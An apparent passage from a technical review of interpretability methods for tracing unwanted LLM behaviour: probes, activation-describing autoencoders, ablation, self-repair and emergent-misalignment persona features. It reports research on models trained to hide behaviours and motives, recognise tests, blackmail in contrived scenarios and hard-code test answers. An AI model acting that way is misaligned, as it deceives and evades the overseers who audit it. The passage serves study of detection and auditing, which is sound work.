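The same lack of response can therefore reflect three conditions. The output may be silent, which alone is not evidence about the rest of the network. The readout may be recoverable, meaning that the signal still reaches the last step and a small change there restores it. Or the representation may have weakened. In the right-hand column, B's contribution to the four numbers had shrunk to about a hundredth of its original length, and it could not be detected with either the old bias or a linear probe. Some information remained, but so little that slight noise obscured it.

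Training the other 15 outputs weakened B because B was independent of the features they represent. B only interfered with those outputs, so shrinking its contribution reduced their errors. When the researchers trained the same outputs with B always absent from the input, its contribution did not shrink at all.

These findings may not apply to a chatbot. Samanta and colleagues knew which input was B, but nobody can identify an input that corresponds to flattery. Flattery also overlaps with politeness, encouragement and much else that the model needs, so training on other tasks might preserve it instead of weakening it. The repair also depended on a simple readout. When the network had one more trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In a network with a smoother output function, suppression made the output about twenty times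 smaller but left its AUROC at 0.851, so there was little to recover. A language model has dozens of layers, and no single bias is likely to control whether it flatters.

### Information that is present but unused

With the compressing part frozen, a linear probe detected B even though the network's output did not depend on it, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be in another layer, on another token, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read, as it was for the decision trees in the table. Researchers can use more flexible probes, but these are also better at learning the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective. It is probably best to try both, each with its own random-label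 control.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. Their method removes a property from the activations and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. One way to remove it is to train a linear probe, delete the direction it relies on, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting one direction is not enough, because the model may carry the same information along others. In experiments on BERT, an early language model, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much that property mattered to the model's predictions.

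If the developer in the flattery example had found a strong probe signal, the natural next step would have been amnesic probing. If removing the signal also stopped the remaining flattery on unusual prompts, the model was probably using that signal. But removing one property can also affect others. When Samanta and colleagues deleted B's direction, detection of B fell to chance, and the error on A, which shared the axis, more than doubled. A behaviour that depended on A would have changed too, and a researcher could have wrongly attributed the change to B. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage any removal does, but it doesn't reveal this kind of side effect. To find it, researchers would have to check the neighbouring properties one by one.

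### Activations that predict a relapse

Activations can also help explain why unwanted behaviour sometimes returns in inoculated models under prompts that look nothing like the inoculation prompt. For instance, earlier work found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model trained with an instruction to be malicious and evil.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether such prompts put the model into a similar internal state. They fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on five sets of bad advice (medical, financial, legal, security and extreme sports), always with the malicious system prompt. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt, and 48.1% of the time with the malicious one.

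The researchers then tried a range of other system prompts. For each one, they recorded the activation on the last token before the answer and measured its cosine similarity to the average activation over the training examples. They measured misbehaviour on a different set of questions, so that the two measurements could not agree merely because the questions were the same. For comparison, they used a separate model to measure how similar in meaning each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt.

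The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how much of the behaviour they brought back. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the order tends to be reversed. Besides misalignment, Kwon and colleagues studied a harmless habit of writing in capital letters, which they had suppressed by inoculation in the same way.

| Behaviour and model | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
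|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion weights | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion weights | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion weights | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A prompt that forbids capital letters shares most of its wording with the inoculation prompt, which asks for them, but has the opposite effect. This may explain the negative values for capital letters.

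A developer could use this measure to rank thousands of candidate prompts with little compute, then test only the most suspicious ones. It requires the original training examples or the inoculation prompt, so it would not help with a cue that nobody knows about. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards activations, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation and had no such choice for the text measure. The results are correlational, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. Just before it answers, a model may already represent the kind of answer it is about to give. If so, similar activations could be an early sign of the relapse rather than its cause.

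### Reading activations as text

A probe can only look for a property that somebody has thought to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that does not need labels. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

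FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The tool has helped to find the source of an unwanted behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, Russian appeared in the descriptions before the user had written anything that hinted at it. The only apparent clue, the word "vodka", came later, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and later found such examples in the data.

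NLAs may also help when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned one in its own text. The descriptions also referred to a test in two of 50 transcripts of real coding work (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. The measure can miss awareness. On a blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, though the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long.

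The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions can include invented details. A description of a passage about Korean history may name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more credence to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased under the same kind of training. A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the description only has to contain enough information for the reconstructor to do its job, and in its artificial test cases the two models developed private codes made of false statements. Anthropic's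 researchers looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Researchers can also use an NLA to test whether the model uses what the description mentions. In one experiment, a system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the description to mention a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This produced odd answers more often than a random change of the same kind did.

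In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing NLAs to models that had been fine-tuned further. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same neutral prompt and had the verbaliser describe the difference. For models trained to conceal a secret word, the descriptions revealed the word in most cases, often on tokens that come before the user's message. The results were weaker for three models with emergent misalignment. An AI agent used the descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had taught, and its conclusions received an average grade of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models and 3.55 for the best available method. The descriptions were mostly about the genre of the text, and the agent's conclusions rarely mentioned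 the misalignment.

Misalignment that appears only with a cue is harder still. An independent researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples of the helpful chat that Dubiński's team had used as a remedy. The software had silently added Qwen's default system prompt to every example, and the prompt's sentence identifying the model as Qwen became a cue. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with that sentence and 2.1% of the time without it. The original model gave no misaligned answers in either case. Two more training runs produced similar gaps.

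The researcher then used a published NLA to describe the model's activations. Without the cue, the descriptions were indistinguishable from those of the original model on all five scored qualities. With the cue, they sounded more like a person and less like a tool, but no more harmful. The randomly chosen answers included almost no misaligned ones, so the lack of a difference in harmfulness doesn't show that the method failed. When the researcher compared misaligned answers with good ones, descriptions of the eighth token separated the two groups on three of the qualities, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84. The model had already begun answering by then, so the NLA had detected misbehaviour in progress. The experiment provides no evidence that it can find the tendency when the cue is absent.

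### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure how much such tools help by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an investigator finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, deference to users who are wrong and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

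The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. Chat alone succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most successful tool reached 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings, and the model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

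The tools that read or changed activations included activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation as a few active features that people can often interpret. Their effect depended on how the model had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points.

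An SAE did help in one case. The agent had found a model's hostility to AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts, but it succeeded in eight when SAE features about AI governance guided its questions. Generating varied prompts worked better still, with 15 successes out of 16. In another case, a model cheated by hard-coding the answers to tests, and the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw these features but kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces the right evidence without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion. Some tools were misleading. Steering a model towards honesty made it admit to faults it did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

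These figures are about discovering an unknown behaviour, whereas a developer whose model keeps flattering people already knows what to look for. Flattery was also one of the behaviours the agent found reliably by chatting. The AuditBench models had learned not to admit their misbehaviour but still showed it, so the benchmark does not measure how well a tool detects a behaviour that has stopped appearing. The planted behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than months of ordinary training.

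AuditBench did not include NLAs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a comparable test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during RL. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. Investigating agents had to find the motive behind these habits. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The choice of layer was critical, because explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the idea of pleasing a reward model.

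When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the fictitious study almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. Agents that could search all the training data did worse. They seemed to assume the problem had started in post-training and spent most of their effort looking there.

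## Removing a suspected internal cause and reading the result

A probe or an activation description can suggest that something inside a model produces an unwanted behaviour. A stronger test is to ablate the suspected part, which means removing it while the model runs. If the behaviour largely disappears and the model otherwise works normally, that part probably contributed to it. If nothing changes, the result is much less conclusive, because models often compensate for what researchers remove.

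### How ablation works

Suppose a developer suspects that a model flatters its users because of one direction in its activations. The developer counts how often the model flatters on a fixed set of prompts, then runs the same prompts with the direction ablated at one layer, so that the later layers work from the edited activation, and counts again. If *d* is the direction, scaled to length one, each activation *h* becomes:

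*h*′ = *h* − (*d*·*h*)*d*

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let *d* be (0.6, 0.8) and *h* be (2, 1). Then *d*·*h* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from *h* and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of *d* and this new activation is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along *d*.

This version is called zero ablation because it sets the amount along *d* to zero. But the model may never produce a value of zero. If the amount averages 1.5 over ordinary prompts, later layers may depend on roughly that amount, and a zero could disrupt them in ways unrelated to flattery. Mean ablation sets the amount to its average instead, which gives (1.7, 0.6) in the example. The average has to come from a wide range of text, because an average taken only from conversations in which the model flatters would leave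 most of the flattery signal in place.

Resample ablation replaces the amount along *d* with the amount from a different prompt. If a prompt that gets a candid answer has 0.5 along *d*, the edited activation is (1.1, −0.2). The value is realistic, but the result depends on which prompt supplied it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used replacements from 15 other prompts for each test. On average, these reduced the removed layer's own contribution to about zero, but individual replacements varied a great deal.

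Researchers can also ablate whole parts of a model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and researchers can remove one, several or all of them.

### Controls for an ablation

An edit can stop a model flattering people simply by damaging it so badly that it writes nonsense. To check for this, researchers repeat the experiment, removing the same number of random directions at the same layers. They also check that the model's answers still make sense and that its unrelated abilities are intact. It would also be useful to test whether the model can still encourage a nervous beginner or write a flatterer's lines in a play. If it can't, the removed direction represents something broader than flattery.

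A random control can remove as many directions as the real edit but much less of the activation. Nadaf removed up to four directions from activations of 5,120 numbers. Four random directions hold on average about 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length, whereas directions that a model uses heavily hold much more. His random control matched the number of directions and the layers but not this share, so, as he acknowledges, it cannot separate the effect of the particular directions he removed from the effect of removing any directions that the model relies on.

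A programming error can also leave the model unchanged, which looks exactly like a null result. Nadaf's code counted how many times the edit ran and rejected any training run in which the count was zero, a check that takes almost no extra work.

Researchers look for redundant causes by removing several components together. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a paper on how models recover from corrupted inputs, describes a design for disabling four, six or all eight attention heads in a layer, with three random selections for each number. The chance that at least one of the three selections includes both heads of a particular pair is about 50% with four heads and about 90% with six, but disabling six also causes more general damage.

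A large effect from removing a feature can also be misleading. Researchers often ablate (remove) the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and treat those whose removal does the most damage as the most important. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same model from different random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. If the damaging removals had identified features that mattered to the model, those features should have recurred more often than average.

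This happens because of how SAEs represent a few very large activation values. In the affected models, nearly all the variation in activations lies along one direction, and the SAE reconstructs it by adding several features whose components in other directions cancel out. Suppose it represents the activation (10, 0) as (5, 3) + (5, −3). Removing the first feature leaves (5, −3), which changes the second number from 0 to −3. Delisle and Tan found that such errors accounted for 88 to 100% of the average damage in four models. When they trained SAEs without the dominant direction and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred. A developer who finds an apparently crucial flattery feature should check whether it also appears in a second SAE.

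### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues discovered how strongly a model can compensate for a removed part while studying a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer's attention part and MLP in two ways. The direct effect is how much a part's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers remove the part and let the later layers run on the changed input.

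For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It ought to have been at least as large, because removing a part also deprives later layers of information they use. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score.

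Suppose one layer adds 10 points to a score, but later layers restore 7 of them when it is removed, so the score falls by 3. Another layer adds 4 points and nothing compensates for its removal, so the score falls by 4. A researcher who ranked the two layers by ablation would put the second first, although the first contributes more than twice as much in the intact model.

When later components compensate for the one removed, a real cause can easily appear to have no effect. If a component accounts for 30 points of a 60% rate of flattery, and later components make up for 70% of its loss, removing it lowers the rate by only 9 points, to 51%. With 100 answers in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so a researcher would probably report no effect.

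Researchers do not know why models repair themselves. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training occasionally breaks a component, which would make backups useful, but they did not test the idea.

Some repair happens without a backup component taking over. Before a model computes its output, a step called LayerNorm rescales the activation to a standard size. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this step can offset an ablation. Suppose an activation has length 10, with 5 of it pointing towards the right answer, so rescaling gives 5/10 = 0.5. One head supplies 0.5 of those 5, along with much that is unrelated to the answer. Removing the head leaves 4.5 towards the right answer and a total length of 8,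 which gives 0.56. The right answer's score therefore rises even though the head was contributing to it.

The paper reports a rise of this kind after zero ablation of a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small model. No later layer could have compensated, so LayerNorm must have been responsible.

Researchers can check for self-repair by removing a component while holding all later components at their values from the original run. If the score of a flattering answer falls sharply under this restriction but hardly changes in an ordinary ablation, later components are compensating. Researchers still need the ordinary test, because the restricted one can miss components that act through later ones. In the study by McGrath and colleagues, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work by supplying information to later layers.

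### Redundancy in refusal

When two causes are both active and each is enough to produce the behaviour, a researcher can observe both before removing either. Self-repair is harder to anticipate because the backup may do nothing until something else fails. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues found evidence of such backups for refusal in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B (*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, 2026).

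Many of the SAE features that mattered for refusal were inactive when the models refused normally. They became active only after the researchers suppressed others, and suppressing only the initially active features often did not stop the refusals. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features almost never had an effect, so general damage to the models does not explain the result.

Backups could sustain an unwanted behaviour in the same way. If a researcher recorded which features were active during flattery and removed them all, the model might still flatter, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that none of those features had caused it. The evidence comes from two fairly small models, which differed considerably in how their features depended on one another. More generally, *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) showed that a behaviour can remain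 recoverable while the targeted SAE feature stays suppressed.

### The toxic persona feature

Researchers have searched hardest for a single internal cause in the case of emergent misalignment. Training a model on bad advice about cars or on bad advice about health makes it broadly malicious, which suggests that both results may have the same internal cause. Wang and colleagues looked for that cause in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that divides activations into 2.1 million features.

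The researchers compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment. They kept 1,000 features that had become more active and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. From these, they selected the ten that induced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was also active in every emergently misaligned model the team examined.

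Steering one feature suppresses misalignment in models trained on such different data, which is good evidence that the models have something in common. It is weaker evidence that the feature causes most of their misalignment, because steering can push the feature further than it would ever go by itself. If the feature has a value of 2 in a misaligned model, ablation lowers it to 0, but steering might lower it to −5. A model pushed that far away from toxicity may behave well regardless of what made it misbehave. The other nine features could also suppress misalignment, so it remains unclear whether there is one cause or several.

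### Why the features that change most may not be causes

Wang and colleagues ranked the features by how much their activation had risen, and the toxic persona feature came tenth. The nine above it had less control over the behaviour. This is not surprising, because fine-tuning a model on bad health advice also changes how it represents medicine and the length and tone of its answers, and some features change only because the behaviour itself has changed. A feature that changes slightly may have a large influence, but a search that starts with the largest changes would discard it.

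*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, December 2025) describes a way to search for candidate causes using only the misbehaving model. The researchers sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, one showing the unwanted behaviour and one not, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to the difference.

The direct way to do this would be to mean-ablate each feature in turn and measure how much less likely the bad answer became. With about 2 million features, this would take far too many runs. Attribution approximates all of the results at once:

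contribution ≈ −(*g*·*d*) × ((*a* − *ā*)·*d*)

Here *a* is the activation on a token of the prompt, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *d* is the feature's direction. The gradient *g* describes how small changes in the activation affect the loss, which is higher when the answer is less likely. The first factor measures how much the answer depends on the feature, and the second measures how far the feature is above its usual level.

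Suppose a feature for medicine is 4 above its average but has a gradient of only −0.01, so its contribution is 0.04. A feature for contempt is 0.5 above its average with a gradient of −0.5, so its contribution is 0.25. The contempt feature contributes about six times as much even though it has changed only an eighth as much. The researchers average each feature's contribution over the prompt and subtract the same average for the good answer, so that features which make any answer to that prompt more likely largely cancel out.

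Researchers tested the method on 35 pairs of answers from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The 100 features with the highest attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activation had changed most, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have, a behaviour closely related to flattery.

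The same feature ranked first for both misalignment and undesirable validation. It responds to angry political commentary, and steering with it makes a model write incendiary text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Developers would normally treat these as separate problems, and might not suspect that suppressing one could affect the other. Because these results come from steering, they are stronger evidence that the feature can produce both behaviours than of how much of either it normally produces.

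The approximation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's current value and its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the approximation is poor on a plateau, where a small change makes no difference but a large one would. Redundant causes can create a plateau. If two features each make a flattering answer almost certain, slightly weakening either one changes nothing, so both receive low scores. A backup feature that is inactive in the intact model also scores close to zero, because its activation is not above its usual level. Attribution is therefore a good way to choose candidates for ablation, but a low score cannot rule a feature out.

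### Removing a shared subspace

Wang and colleagues found their feature by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf wanted to know whether a shared cause exists before the harmful training begins. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations reflected the speaker's supposed character.

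He repeated this in four domains, including code, and found the four main directions of difference in each. The sets from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score less than 0.001. He saved a combined set, the persona subspace, before running the harmful fine-tunes in this experiment, so it could not be a by-product of them.

The subspace is the set of directions whose removal during training had prevented misalignment. In that experiment, Nadaf trained the model on reckless financial advice and stopped removing the subspace before testing, so the results reflect what the model had learned. In a second experiment, he removed the subspace from an already misaligned model only while it answered. The table also gives the narrow behaviour, the proportion of answers in the training domain that were reckless in the same way as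 the training data.

| Edit | Misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed during training | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace removed during training | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| None (already misaligned model) | 27.9% | Not reported |
| Persona subspace removed while answering | 17.7% | Not reported |
| Random subspace removed while answering | 28.2% | Not reported |

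The results differ sharply from those for the random subspace, and the answers became more coherent, so the edit did not simply break the model. But Nadaf had required in advance that the narrow behaviour stay within 5 percentage points of its original level, and he reports the result as a failure because it fell by 90 points.

The loss of the narrow behaviour is consistent with a common cause. Giving reckless financial advice may be one expression of a generally reckless character, so removing that character would also remove the advice. But the edit may instead have left the model unable to represent any bad character, even a villain in a story it is asked to write. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations.

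Both scores also come from the same judge's alignment rating of each answer, so any edit that makes every answer much better aligned will lower both, however it works. The fall from 0.902 to 0.000 therefore adds little evidence beyond the first column.

Nadaf ruled out some simpler explanations. The subspace overlaps with a direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, so removing the subspace might have worked by disturbing that character. When he excluded the overlap from the edit, misalignment was still 0.0%. Misalignment also stayed low when he trained for a second pass through the data, at 0.024% of answers, compared with 25.3% without the edit. He also added the subspace's main direction to the original model, which had no harmful training. At the highest strength that left the answers coherent, 45.4% were misaligned, whereas a random direction of the same size produced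 no misaligned answers.

The second experiment is more relevant to a developer dealing with a persistent behaviour, because most developers discover the problem after training. Removing the subspace from the finished model eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, with a margin of error from 17% to 52%. The trained model may have other routes to the same behaviour, or the edit may be less effective at that stage. The result is consistent with the misalignment having one main cause during training and several by the end.

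### Transplanting a direction

If a direction causes misalignment, adding it to a model that never had the harmful training should make that model misaligned too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-32B in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They found a misalignment direction in a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, using the standard method of subtracting average activations, and added it to models that shared only their pretraining with that copy.

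The transplant produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction, or about 23 answers in 800 compared with 9. The effect also appeared on 20 questions that the researchers had not used to find the direction, where 6.3% of answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% with no edit. The 2.83% is an average over three training runs. A fourth run produced too few misaligned answers to yield a direction, so the average covers only runs in which the harmful training had clearly worked.

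This is modest evidence that the models share a mechanism. The transplant failed in one important case: the direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800 in the ordinary instruction-tuned model without further training. Drake and Eberstadt had also built a second direction from the instruction-tuned model alone, and it raised the rate to 11.5%.

The researchers then removed directions from a model that bad medical advice had misaligned. Removing the model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code model did not help. Removing the second direction did not help either, and left the rate at 27.3%. That direction could cause misalignment in an aligned model, but this misaligned model did not depend on it. Researchers therefore need to remove a suspected cause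 from the model that misbehaves as well as add it to one that does not.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that training on different harmful datasets produces a partly shared set of directions. They compared the directions for four datasets after correcting for variation common to all activations. The cosine similarity was 0.27 for code and medical advice, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs. Separate training runs on the same code data gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so imprecise measurement does not explain the low values.

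Soligo and colleagues had found similarities above 0.8 between datasets. The correction may explain part of the disagreement, since it lowered the similarity between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The models and training methods also differed, which can matter a great deal. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned if they trained a small add-on to the weights, and 0.3% if they trained all the weights. A cause that researchers find in a model organism trained with a small add-on may not exist in a model that learned the same task another way.

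Drake and Eberstadt also tried to prevent misalignment by steering models away from the harmful direction throughout their training on bad medical advice. Misalignment instead rose from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-weight model and from 24.2% to 49.7% in a 7-billion-weight model. Steering with random directions of the same size did not increase it.

They tentatively suggest that training compensated for the steering. If training favours a value of 3 along the direction and steering always subtracts 2, the model can learn to produce 5, and it will still produce 5 when the steering stops. Nadaf's edit prevents this because it sets the value to zero whatever the model produces. A developer who saw misalignment rise after steering might conclude that the direction was the wrong target, even if the problem was that steering subtracted a fixed amount.

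## Finding out why a trait survives data filtering

Models acquire their behaviours through training, so researchers can also look for the source of a behaviour in the training data. The obvious test is to remove the examples that show the behaviour and train again. The behaviour often survives, and in June 2026 Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team published a study of why.

The team already had reason to suspect supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions whose only post-training was SFT. The two sets behaved very similarly on tests of misconduct, refusal and cheating, and on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The researchers had not expected this, and they do not claim that it holds for other companies' models.

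### Three traits and seven explanations

The filtering study covers three traits that Gemini has after SFT. Negative emotion is distress when a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong. Another model rates this distress from 0 to 10. Date confusion is disbelief that the year is 2026. To measure it, the researchers use 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026, and count how often the model expresses doubt in its reasoning or answer. They test for blackmail with a modified version of the contrived scenario in which Claude models had blackmailed engineers.

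Google DeepMind lists seven reasons why filtering might fail to remove such a trait. The simplest is that the filter misses mild examples. It may catch open despair but keep a slightly gloomy apology, and the model may generalise from the mild form to the strong one. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated to the trait.

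Two explanations build on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which training leads a model to adopt the character that best fits the data. Some examples may reveal that the assistant is Gemini, letting the model fill in the rest from what it read about Gemini during pretraining. Or the model may infer the character from the SFT answers, because an assistant that writes this way would probably also doubt the date. Removing the answers about dates would still leave thousands of others that suggest the same character.

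The prompts could also be responsible. If none of them resembles the test, the training data don't show the model how to behave there, so it falls back on behaviour learned in pretraining. A model trained only on trick questions might also start treating every prompt as a trick, even if the answers it was trained on were good. Finally, pretraining may have fixed the trait so firmly that it would appear after any SFT.

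A stricter filter might catch the mild examples, but it would not supply missing prompts or undo anything learned in pretraining.

### How post-training diffing works

To choose between the explanations, the team used post-training diffing, which exchanges parts of two training pipelines and retrains. One pipeline must produce a model with the trait and the other a model without it. The researchers compared Gemini 3 Flash with Olmo 3, an open model with a different pretrained model, different SFT prompts and different answers. The method has three steps:

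1. Train Gemini's pretrained model on Olmo's prompts and Olmo's answers. If the trait still appears, either pretraining fixed it or neither set of prompts specifies how to behave. If it disappears, pretraining alone is not enough to cause it.
2. Train the same pretrained model on Olmo's prompts, but with answers from a Gemini model. If the trait appears, Gemini's own prompts are not needed to produce it. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the trait may have come from Gemini's answers to prompts that Olmo's data lack.
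3. If the trait is absent after step 1 and present after step 2, the answers must be responsible, because nothing else changed. Mix the two sets of answers in different ways, retraining each time, to find out which ones matter.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data. The original answers in that data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the Gemini answers. The team also had Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 answer every prompt, to check that the results did not depend on some quirk of Olmo's data.

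### What the Gemini results rule out

Date confusion and blackmail appeared when Gemini 3 Flash trained on Gemini's answers but not when it trained on Olmo's, so pretraining alone did not determine them. Both traits also appeared with Olmo's prompts, so Gemini's prompts could not be the cause either. That leaves mild examples, subliminal learning and the two persona explanations. Results with Kimi's and GLM's answers fitted this pattern, and students generally scored higher on a trait when their teacher did.

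Olmo almost never notices the opportunity for blackmail, possibly because it is not capable enough, and Gemini noticed it slightly less often after training on Olmo's answers. This cannot explain the whole difference in blackmail, because even when Gemini did notice the opportunity, it was less likely to act on it than the models trained on other answers.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and changing which model wrote the answers made little difference. Something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts probably contributes, perhaps because only those prompts bring out answers full of frustration, but the team did not investigate further. Pretraining seems to matter too, since Olmo's pretrained model showed much less distress than Gemini's after training on the same data.

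If Gemini had merely learned its own name and inferred the rest from it, the three traits should have appeared and disappeared together. They did not, which the team counts as evidence against simple versions of that explanation.

### Why swapping answers tells more than deleting them

The researchers next mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the proportion of Gemini answers, while blackmail was noisier and appeared with fewer of them. Neither trait seemed to be switched on by a handful of examples.

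They then tested subsets chosen mostly by guessing what might matter. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, and in 540 at least one involved role-play. For each subset, they either swapped the answers or dropped the prompts. The table shows the results for date confusion with the date-related prompts. The results for blackmail with the role-play prompts followed the same pattern.

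| Answers to the subset | Gemini's answers to all other prompts | Olmo's answers to all other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Trait appears | Trait appears |
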